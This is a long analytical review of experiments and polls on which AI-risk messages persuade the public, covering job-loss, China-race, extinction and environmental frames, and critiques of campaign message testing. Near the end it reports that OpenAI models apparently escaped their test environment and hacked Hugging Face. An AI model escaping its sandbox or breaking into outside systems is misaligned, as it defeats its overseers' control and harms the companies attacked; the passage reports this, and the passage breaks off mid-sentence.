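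The same November 2023 survey also included a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge cases whose features vary at random. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used it in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* to compare how people weigh the costs and benefits of AI with those of economic globalization. According to a PoliSciData summary, the results point to an emerging partisan divide in the United States and suggest that prices, not just jobs, may drive public support or backlash. If so, a message about jobs leaves out something people care about, and an opponent could answer it by promising cheaper goods. The partisan divide does not independently confirm the Public Opinion Quarterly result, because both come from the same survey.

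### How a security message could favor acceleration

National-security messages can backfire for campaigners who want AI companies to slow down. Hearing that China might build powerful AI first can make people more worried about the technology and therefore less willing to restrain it at home.

For example, a hypothetical voter at first thinks only about accidents. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent if American companies continue at full speed and 5 percent if they slow down, so she favors slowing down. Then an advertisement persuades her that a Chinese lead would add a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. She thinks China has a 20 percent chance of taking the lead if American companies continue and a 50 percent chance if they slow down alone. For simplicity, she adds the risks together.

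| Choice | Accident risk | Added risk from a Chinese lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 10% | 20% of 30% = 6% | 16% |
| Slow down alone | 5% | 50% of 30% = 15% | 20% |
| Slow down together with China | 5% | 20% of 30% = 6% | 11% |

She now thinks AI is more dangerous whatever the United States does, but she would rather the country go at full speed than slow down alone. She would prefer an agreement to either if she believes China would keep it. The same fear can therefore lead people to support a race or a treaty, depending on whether they trust the rival.

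An experiment could show this in real voters only by finding that a single message raised concern about AI and also lowered support for restraint. The closest existing test measured policy views but not concern about AI.

### An arms-race experiment from before ChatGPT

That test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report that the Centre for the Governance of AI published in January 2019. All the American respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning and the United States and China were investing billions in AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles:

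- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilization.

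Everyone then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the article quoting Musk, which warned about war, clearly changed opinion. The chapter reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but does not specify what that is a percentage of. The stay-ahead article, which was about rivalry, did little to change support for either policy.

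But the comparison made it hard for the stay-ahead article to show an effect, because even the control group had read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore measures what an extra argument adds once people are already thinking about rivalry. Mentioning China at all could have a larger effect, which this design cannot detect. Many respondents may also have needed no reminder that China is a rival in AI. In another part of the survey, 52 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States.

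The two warnings about war made much the same claim and differed mainly in the person quoted and in Hawking's appeal to common humanity. Even if one result is significant and the other is not, the difference between them may be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that talk of war works but talk of destroying civilization doesn't.

GovAI concludes instead that messages about an arms race have to explain the trade-off between military investment and cooperation. Most respondents did not see a trade-off. Their answers on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. People who read the Musk article were more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. Respondents also doubted that the two countries could cooperate. On average, they put the likelihood at 40 to 48 percent,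 depending on the problem.

### When voters have to choose between leading and regulating

Recent polls show that most Americans care whether the U.S. leads in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead at 6 or more. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that only 22 percent considered American leadership not too important or not at all important.

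These questions don't mention any downside to leading. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* described the tradeoff in an April 2026 survey and found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents. TIME also reported a poll in which a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing China without domestic regulation, and voters in both parties supported some limits.

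The results suggest that voters can value leadership and still refuse to give up regulation for it. The security frame may still have an effect, because support for strict rules might have been higher without the mention of China. A pollster could test this by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that this worry comes from broader views of China rather than fears about AI. A message about the China race may therefore appeal to an existing fear without teaching people anything about AI's dangers.

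The race frame may also matter more in Washington than among voters. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer argues that the race narrative crowds out meaningful policy and undermines international cooperation. The AI Now Institute traces the narrative's use in debates over antitrust, data privacy and government support for AI. Race arguments could weaken regulation even if the public never accepts them.

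### Rules for the workplace, the police and the battlefield

A newer experiment compares attitudes to AI at work and in war but does not test messages about either. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and their scope (national or international).

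Every respondent did this for the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in each area. The experiment therefore did not compare people who saw one type of risk with people who did not. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second.

| Area | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national rules |
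|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 (not significant) | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

People preferred safety by about the same margin in all three areas. Their preference for international rules was at least twice as strong for warfare as for either of the other two. One would expect the opposite if military uses of AI made people think only of winning. But the text on warfare mentioned arms races and the laws of war and did not name a rival. Across all three areas combined, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

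Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred. Battiston and colleagues likewise found that the job-loss speech affected left and right similarly. In both studies, people judged ideas with no party label.

The random order allows something closer to a test of framing. Some people answered the workplace questions after reading about warfare, and others answered them before. If thinking about war makes people more willing to sacrifice safety for innovation, those who read about warfare first should be more willing to do so in their workplace answers.

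### The missing comparison with extinction

None of these experiments includes a message saying that AI could cause human extinction. Hawking's warning about destroying civilization comes closest, but it concerned war between countries. Hoes and Gilardi did compare headlines about existential risk with headlines about immediate harms, but did not test job loss separately. No known experiment compares answers to the same policy questions among people randomly assigned to an extinction message, a job-loss message or a China message.

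Comparing results across these studies can't show which message worked better. Battiston and colleagues asked people in three countries whether politicians should intervene, while Roniger measured Americans' support for a federal regulator. The texts also differed in length.

A proper comparison would be expensive because the differences between messages are probably small. Suppose about 60 percent of people support a regulator, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two messages at the usual threshold. The number of people they need for each message is:

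2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200

Testing messages about extinction, jobs and national security alongside a control group would require nearly 17,000 people, about 50% more than Battiston and colleagues recruited. Forced-choice tests need far fewer people because each respondent compares several messages. Campaigners have used these tests to rank warnings about jobs and weapons against warnings about extinction.

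## Forced-choice tests that rank AI risk messages

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations asked a sample of Americans to choose among short warnings about AI. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about existential risk did worst. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Blue State is a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations is a think tank in Brussels.

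Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the three organizations, consider extinction from AI a real danger but doubt that warning people about it will lead them to demand regulation. They ran the test to find out which messages might.

### Picking the most and least compelling message

The team recruited 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October through five online panels, with demographic quotas. It weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. It wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

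The test used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 appearances. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per respondent, or roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey. A simple way to score it is:

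Score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times. Its score is (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A message about extinction that also appears 3,500 times, with 550 "most" picks and 1,250 "least" picks, scores −0.2. Analysts often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but the two methods usually rank the messages in nearly the same order.

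A message can score from −1 to 1. The average across all 18 is always about zero, because every question produces one "most" pick and one "least" pick. A negative score therefore means that people found a message less compelling than the average message on the list, not that it put them off.

A MaxDiff test avoids the weakness of the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because people can't call all four messages the most compelling. It also gets a lot of information from each person. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people picked at random, it would rarely score more than about 0.03 above or below zero. The true margin is somewhat wider, because each person's 15 answers reflect the same tastes.

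Messages on the same theme sometimes competed with each other. When a jobs message appeared, there was about a one-in-three chance that another jobs message appeared with it, and respondents could choose only one as the most compelling. Likewise, they could choose only one of two extinction messages as the least compelling. The scores therefore slightly understate the gap between the best and worst themes.

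### Jobs first, existential risk last

The table gives the order of the themes and the groups that favored each one more than others did.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that favored it more |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High | People 65 and over with adult children; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
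| Inequality | More "least" picks than "most" | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More "least" picks than "most" | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, who placed it fourth of six |

The three messages about children scored more alike than the messages on any other theme, so exact wording seems to matter less for that theme. This is useful to campaigners who cannot test every sentence.

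Wording mattered a great deal for mental health. The theme's negative score came entirely from one unpopular message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages averaged zero, and without the unpopular one, mental health would have ranked above inequality.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the tactic, meaning the way a message makes its point. For jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than those that told a story or appealed to what other people think. But with only three messages per theme, a single bad sentence can pull down the theme's average, as it did for mental health. Better-written messages might have raised existential risk from last place. The team acknowledges that 18 messages are a tiny share of those it could have tried.

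The misuse frame, represented here by weapons of mass destruction, did better than existential risk. This fits AI Impacts' finding that an argument about catastrophic tools was among the more persuasive arguments for extinction risk. The test included no messages about the environment or competition with China, so it cannot rank those frames.

The team thinks inflation and living costs probably helped the jobs messages in the ranking, and that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons. Both are guesses, and checking them would require repeating the test when these concerns have eased.

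### Differences by age and vote

In a summary on the Centre for Future Generations' website, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In their own breakdown, however, it was worst or second-worst for most groups, and 18- to 24-year-olds placed it above two other themes. That age group is about an eighth of American adults, so if the sample matched the population, its result comes from only about 120 people.

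It also doesn't show that extinction messages move young people more than older people. Scores within each group average zero, so when one theme's score falls, others must rise. If young people care less about messages on children than older people do, existential risk can rank higher among the young even if they find it no more compelling than older people do.

The same caution applies to Trump voters, for whom weapons messages did unusually well. The team attributes this to a worldview focused on security. That is plausible, but Trump voters may instead have responded less to inequality messages, which would leave more "most" picks for the other messages. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some Trump voters only a weapons message and comparing them with Trump voters who read no message.

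### Why a last-place message may still persuade

Suppose researchers take four messages from a forced-choice test and show each one to a separate, randomly chosen group. They ask people whether they would contact their representative, and compare each group's answers with those of a group that read no message. The table shows two invented sets of results, both of which fit the same ranking.

| Message | Forced-choice rank | Effect in case A | Effect in case B |
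|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1 | +12 points | +2 points |
| Children | 2 | +11 points | +1 point |
| Weapons | 3 | +10 points | 0 |
| Extinction | 4 | +9 points | −5 points |

In case A, every message works well, and a campaigner who prefers the extinction frame gives up only 3 points by using it. In case B, the extinction message backfires and the best alternative barely helps. The ranking is identical in both cases, so a campaigner can't use it to tell which is closer to the truth.

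A message that ranks higher could also have a smaller effect on people's views, because people may find a message compelling when they already agree with it. For example, most participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A message telling them so might easily win a forced-choice test but change fewer people's views than an unfamiliar warning that lost.

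Subtracting "least" picks from "most" picks also hides how many people find a message the most compelling. Suppose people pick one message as the most compelling in 30 percent of its appearances and as the least compelling in 40 percent, for a score of −0.1. Another message gets 12 percent and 10 percent, for a score of 0.02. The second message ranks higher, although people pick the first as the most compelling more than twice as often. A candidate who needs a majority might choose the second message because few people dislike it. A group recruiting volunteers might choose the first, since it loses little when a leaflet leaves some people unmoved.

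### Saying what would move you to act

The team wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. But respondents only picked messages, and people often misjudge what would get them to act. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

A strong reaction to a message doesn't always lead to action either. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analyzed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Outrage in the posts predicted how widely they spread but not how many signatures the petitions received.

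People who pick a jobs message as the most compelling may still not act on it politically. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position, so they might take a course rather than write to a senator. This could help explain why Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs did not clearly make people more willing to sign a petition.

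The test is decent evidence that Americans found these extinction messages less compelling than most of the alternatives in October 2025. The claim that jobs and children have the highest potential to mobilize people goes beyond the data, because the test did not measure mobilization.

### Fear of death, fast growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. All three come from research on other subjects.

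According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by clinging to their self-esteem and existing worldview. A reader who learns that AI could kill everyone might therefore reject the claim, partly to stop thinking about it. The team cites studies of conversations with cancer patients and of advertising. It also suggests that AI safety campaigners are unusual in being able to hear such a warning and act on it, which could lead them to overestimate its effect on others.

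People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 8 times its starting value after one year and 512 times after three. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months would predict 4 times after one year and 10 times after three. A warning about AI that rapidly improves itself would sound like science fiction to that person.

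The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The team also cites search data as a sign that stories about AI and suicide attract far more interest than extinction does.

The team addresses an obvious counterexample, nuclear war. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion although no viewer had experienced a nuclear war. The team replies that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. The reply may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to disprove, because one can usually find some shared memory behind a successful film.

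The message test examined none of the three explanations. It recorded which messages people picked, but did not measure their fear, their understanding of growth or how relevant each message was to their lives. The team acknowledges that it inferred the explanations from other fields and calls for controlled experiments.

The ranking only partly fits the explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. Inequality and mental health are concrete and familiar to many people, so personal relevance should have helped those messages. Older people with adult children were especially drawn to the jobs messages, although most people over 65 have retired. They may have been thinking of their children's jobs, but in that case the effect depends on concern for others as much as on personal experience.

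Another, simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters considered it likely. People who don't believe a warning have little reason to call it compelling, however they feel about death. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article was the least credible but still raised perceived risk the most, which suggests that both fear and credibility matter.

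Researchers could test each explanation by changing one feature of a message. To test avoidance of death, they could compare a warning that everyone will die with one that humanity will survive but lose all power over its future. To test misjudged growth, they could give half the readers a short lesson on doubling before they read the message. To test personal relevance, they could set the same catastrophe in the reader's town for some readers and in a distant country for others.

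### The British trial

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, described a large British study of messages designed to raise alarm about AI. He reported that claims of human extinction had largely failed, while AI-enabled warfare and environmental concerns "resonate better". He did not name the group behind the study, but his description fits a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements.

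According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the trial was randomized and preregistered. Its 3,467 British participants read about harms from AI, and the lab measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

In a Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had proposed to divide each sample into eight groups, present different AI harms, and measure people's intentions and concrete actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. The lab also noted that messages that work in a controlled setting might fail in the real world.

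| | American test | British trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Method | Repeated choice among four messages | Randomized trial with reading about AI harms |
| Outcome | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Willingness to act, with a real petition |
| Best result | Jobs, followed by children | Environmental harm |
| Worst result | Existential risk | Human extinction |

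Random assignment makes the British trial better evidence of how a message affects readers. Extinction came last in both the British trial and the American test, and this result is more convincing because the methods and countries differ. The first-place results don't really conflict, since the American test had no environmental messages. Job loss scored well below environmental harm in Britain and might have done so in the United States too.

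An index score of 14 is easy to misread because the essay does not explain what zero stands for. Suppose 100 is the effect of the best message and zero is no effect. If reading about environmental harm raised willingness to act by 20 points, reading about extinction raised it by 2.8. If the environmental effect was only 2 points, the extinction effect was 0.28. The difference would matter a lot to a campaigner, but the index would be the same. In both cases, reading about extinction would have made people slightly more willing to act.

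By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is much stronger evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers the whole sample. The essay does not report whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. If the lab kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. The 95 percent margin of error for a difference in signing between two groups would then be about 6 points, so the trial could easily have missed a small advantage for one message.

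Ng's mention of warfare may refer to what makes people see AI as a threat, rather than what makes them willing to act. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports new research from Social Change Lab, which found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. The harm that frightens people most may not be the one they will campaign about. Ng also wrote that harm to children motivates people to act, but he may have taken that point from elsewhere, since the essay says the trial did not cover children's use of AI companions.

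The trial offers some clues about why the results differ among harms. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on harms they saw as happening now and on harms to others for whom they felt responsible. These are mostly correlations, since a researcher can assign a text at random but not the anger it causes, and people who already campaign may get angry more easily. The news also affected the answers. Anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written comments during the week when people were most outraged that users of the chatbot Grok were making sexual images of real people. A trial in another month might have produced a different ranking.

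*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares a London protest in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a Pennsylvania petition against a data center, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The essay presents the difference as an example of the trial's result in real behavior. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less time than marching through London. The march was also not only about extinction. Transformer reported that a second group with broader aims helped organize it, and that many attendees talked about data centers, water and the theft of artists' work.

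The essay also misreports one of the three psychological explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues' point was that people lack personal experience of an AI takeover. The essay instead credits them with the idea that stories need a hero, a victim and someone to rescue, and that extinction leaves nobody to play these parts. That idea is interesting, but it needs its own test.

### Ng's objection to searching for alarming messages

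Ng strongly disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but his complaint is about organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He thinks they present complex issues one-sidedly to benefit themselves, and that the bad regulation that follows harms the public. He compares this to nuclear power, arguing that oil companies spent years creating fear of it, which held back the building of power plants and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

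Ng proposes judging campaigners partly by their consistency. A group that warned of extinction in 2023, water use in 2025 and job loss in 2026 might have learned something new each year, or it might be promoting whatever polls best. Ng has a stake in which messages succeed, because he supports a White House proposal to stop states from limiting AI development, but this doesn't make his objection wrong.

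The objection is older than the British trial. Ng credits the AI Panic blog for pointing him to the study, and according to the newsletter Ben's Bites, the blog's writer had already complained that the Existential Risk Observatory and the Campaign for AI Safety tested which stories best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction, and adapted them by age, gender and politics. Critics have therefore objected to message testing both when its results supported the extinction frame and when they led campaigners away from it.

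Campaigners can reply that they test messages about harms they believe are real. Someone who worries about extinction, job loss and chatbots that harm children has to mention one of them first, and it isn't dishonest to pick the one people will listen to. Social Change Lab says in its funding request that it aims to turn existing concern into participation. Testing is also common outside the AI safety movement. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026), a report for the consultancy Teneo, used a randomized trial with 2,004 British adults to find which arguments about AI shift attitudes.

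This reply has some merit, but Trippenbach and colleagues make it harder to defend in one respect. They explain that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a tragic case can make AI-related suicides seem more frequent than they may be. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". A true story can still leave an audience with a false idea of the risk. Saying how often such cases happen would help, though it might make the story less effective.

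The team hopes that pressure over everyday harms will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and transparency rules, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. It has published this plan, but someone who signs a petition about children's chatbots may never read it. That does little harm if the petition asks for audits and the signer wants them. It would be worse to use the signature as support for a pause in AI development that the signer never considered.

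The team warns that a campaign about children might win only age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without making anyone safer from a catastrophe. The top-ranked message may therefore be a poor choice for a group mainly concerned about extinction, unless the policy it leads people to support also addresses that risk.

Accuracy is the more serious problem, because neither kind of test measures whether a message is true. An exaggerated warning may do better than a careful one. The environment was the top theme in the British trial, and Ng argues that the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage data centers do. He gives no figures, and the damage varies among data centers, but a campaign guided only by the scores would have no reason to check whether its message was accurate.

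The forum post *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an organization that would turn audience research into a neutral guide for informing the public about AI, as the British group Climate Outreach does for climate change. As a smaller step, campaigners could now ask independent experts, including some who disagree with the campaign, to check every message before testing it, and drop any that fail the check.

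## Campaign polling and focus groups

Parties and advocacy groups also pay for research on how to talk about AI, usually to win an election or pass a law. In November 2026 the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced such a project with an initial budget of $1.1 million, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The group had already spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more AI regulation in that year's midterm elections.

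Such research can be sound, but the client's goal affects which messages the researchers test and what they count as success.

### Blue Rose Research on jobs and living costs

Blue Rose Research is the firm of David Shor, a prominent Democratic data analyst. In March 2026 it published a slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, arguing that voters see AI and the cost of living as one problem. The firm names no client in the slides, but it judges messages by whether they win support for Democrats. The slides combine several online surveys taken between December 2025 and March 2026. The table comes from the 11 March survey, which had 6,594 respondents.

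| Concern | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| The government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% |
| Young people will find fewer jobs because of AI | 79% |
| AI will eliminate industries faster than new ones appear | 77% |
| AI will drive down wages for people like you | 72% |
| You or a family member will lose a job within a year because of AI | 56% |
| You or a family member will lose a job within a year (no cause given) | 52% |

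The last two rows are odd because anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so at least as many people should worry about losing a job for any reason as about losing one to AI. Mentioning AI apparently made some people more concerned, so the 56 percent is probably due in part to the question's wording.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, got a lower figure by asking only about people's own jobs. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, in which 27 percent of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years and 47 percent were not worried at all. In both surveys, a much smaller share of people feared for their own household than feared for society in Blue Rose's first three rows. This fits the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which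 a warning about job losses increased demand for political action without making people think their own jobs were less secure.

Blue Rose Research published no test of a message about extinction or loss of control, so its slides are not evidence that messages about jobs work better than messages about extinction. The closest question was whether AI would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans. Sixty-nine percent chose harmful and 17 percent beneficial. Those who chose "harmful" may have been thinking of extinction, but they could equally have been thinking of mass unemployment.

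### Votes as the measure of success

Blue Rose Research usually tests messages in survey experiments and measures how they change people's political preferences. In its *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026), for example, a message succeeded if it moved voters to support a Democratic candidate.

Changing how people vote is different from changing what they think about AI. Suppose one message raises support for an AI regulator by 8 points in both parties but leaves voting intentions unchanged, while another raises support for the regulator by 1 point and for Democrats by 2. The first would help a campaign for the regulator more, and the second would help a Democratic candidate more. An extinction message could change people's views on AI and still do badly on Blue Rose's measure, especially if voters saw no difference between the parties on the issue.

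The March slides summarize experiments on more than 1,000 short videos. Blue Rose Research concludes that videos with "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The example script predicts that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It then promises a guaranteed job, protected income, free health care and secure housing, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. A viewer could like any of these promises without being moved by the prediction, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the warning about job loss.

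Another set of slides, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), gives test results for individual messages that candidates for governor might use. Blue Rose prepared the slides for America Is All In, a climate coalition.

| Message | Rise in support | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make high-stakes decisions | 1.9 points | 95th |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 points | 92nd |
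| Protect artists and writers from having their work copied | 1.3 points | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | 1.3 points | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and the billionaires building data centers | 0.6 points | 30th |
| Oppose data centers that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 points | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 points | 20th |

The percentile compares a message with others that Blue Rose has tested. *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance*, an article about a separate project, describes the comparison group as every message the firm has ever tested. If the same is true here, the typical political message raises support by between 0.6 and 1.3 points, and an excellent one by only about 2.

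The message about human decisions sounds a little like the loss-of-control frame, but it is a promise that a person will be accountable for decisions about health care, job applications and legal rights. It does not mention AI systems escaping control.

The data-center messages scored surprisingly low, given that higher utility bills were the top concern about data centers in the same research. When Blue Rose Research showed people pairs of concerns and asked which was worse, respondents picked utility costs 64 percent of the time. Yet two messages about those costs did worse than most. One of them contained a partisan attack, which some people may have disliked. As with the forced-choice rankings, the concern people pick most often may not be the one that changes their vote.

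*UK Compass*, a study by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that reining in billionaire tech power was the only frame that appealed to both Green voters and voters for the right-wing party Reform UK. This doesn't conflict with the American result, because the British respondents chose between that frame and a pro-business alternative, while the American test measured whether a message changed anyone's support.

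The gaps in the table are also very small. With a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 23,000 people per message to reliably distinguish a 1.9-point effect from a 0.6-point one. The gas-price test had 5,474 respondents for 21 messages, or about 260 per message if each person saw only one. Adjusting for party and past vote, which predict voting intentions well, can greatly reduce the number needed. If these explained nine-tenths of the differences in people's voting intentions, researchers would need about 2,300 people per message. Showing each person several messages would reduce the number further. The slides for America Is All In give no sample size or margin of error for the messages, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the ranking is due to chance.

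Another poll, by the progressive group Data for Progress, found that an AI message about the cost of living could appeal to swing voters. It surveyed 447 of them in May and June 2026. According to The New Republic's *Swing Voters Want Progressive Populism*, banning AI from using personal data to set wages or prices was among the top issues that would move them to vote Democratic. The magazine's subheading calls this "regulating AI", which is far broader than the ban the voters endorsed.

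A message that does best in a good experiment may still fail in a campaign, because the survey makes people read it, while a campaign has to get their attention first. For this reason, *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* argues that randomized message tests can't show which messages would get noticed among everything else in politics.

### Is the polling propaganda?

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, argued that the affordability slides were a Democratic messaging document presented as an objective study of public opinion.

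ITIF is right about Blue Rose's purpose, since Blue Rose itself measures success by support for Democrats, but that alone doesn't make the answers wrong. Battiston and colleagues had no such purpose and also found that most people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The fairness of Blue Rose's questions is a better test, and ITIF makes several specific complaints about them.

Its strongest complaint is about the choice between workers and technology companies. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited what American companies could earn from the technology. The other was to encourage innovation so that America outcompetes the world, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Fifty-eight percent chose the first option and 20 percent chose the second. Among Trump voters, 50 percent chose the first and 24 percent the second.

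Both options mention a downside, but the first falls on technology companies and the second on workers. A fairer question would give the first option a downside for ordinary people too, such as higher prices. ITIF's own quotation, however, leaves out the words about America outcompeting the world, which are the main attraction of the second option. The result is reasonable evidence that people put workers ahead of company profits, but little evidence of whether they would accept slower economic growth to protect jobs.

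ITIF also claims that Blue Rose primed people by telling them the economy was "already rigged for the elite" and then treated the 64 percent who agreed as confirmation. The published questions don't support this. The phrase comes from Blue Rose's summary for readers of the slides. In December 2025, three months before the main questions about AI and jobs, respondents chose between the statements that America is rigged for the elite and that it is mostly fair. Earlier questions in that December survey could have primed them, but ITIF doesn't identify any.

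ITIF's complaint about selective presentation is also weak. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of burying the finding that 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent were pessimistic, while leading with the 69 percent who expected harm from AI more intelligent than humans. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". The slide also has a more pessimistic result that ITIF does not mention. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent were pessimistic.

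The slides for America Is All In are a better example of misleading presentation. Blue Rose Research summarizes the 69 percent as people who believe "AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society", but the question was about what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans. The summary leaves out that condition, so an answer about hypothetical AI reads as a judgment of the AI people already use.

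ITIF objects most seriously to the script predicting that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs. Blue Rose gives no source for this figure, and ITIF says mainstream economic research comes nowhere near it. "Optimizing disinformation" is a harsh description, but a message can score well on this test, as on the others campaigners use, whether or not it is true.

### Engagious' two rounds of dial tests

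The research company Engagious included catastrophic risk in focus groups it ran in 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious ran two rounds of these dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no sponsor. The stated purpose was to understand reactions to messages about AI risk, and the main conclusion is advice on how to win support for safety rules.

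In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it while running companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

Engagious then rewrote the script, removing the three executives and describing how OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

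Engagious recommends telling the story in this order:

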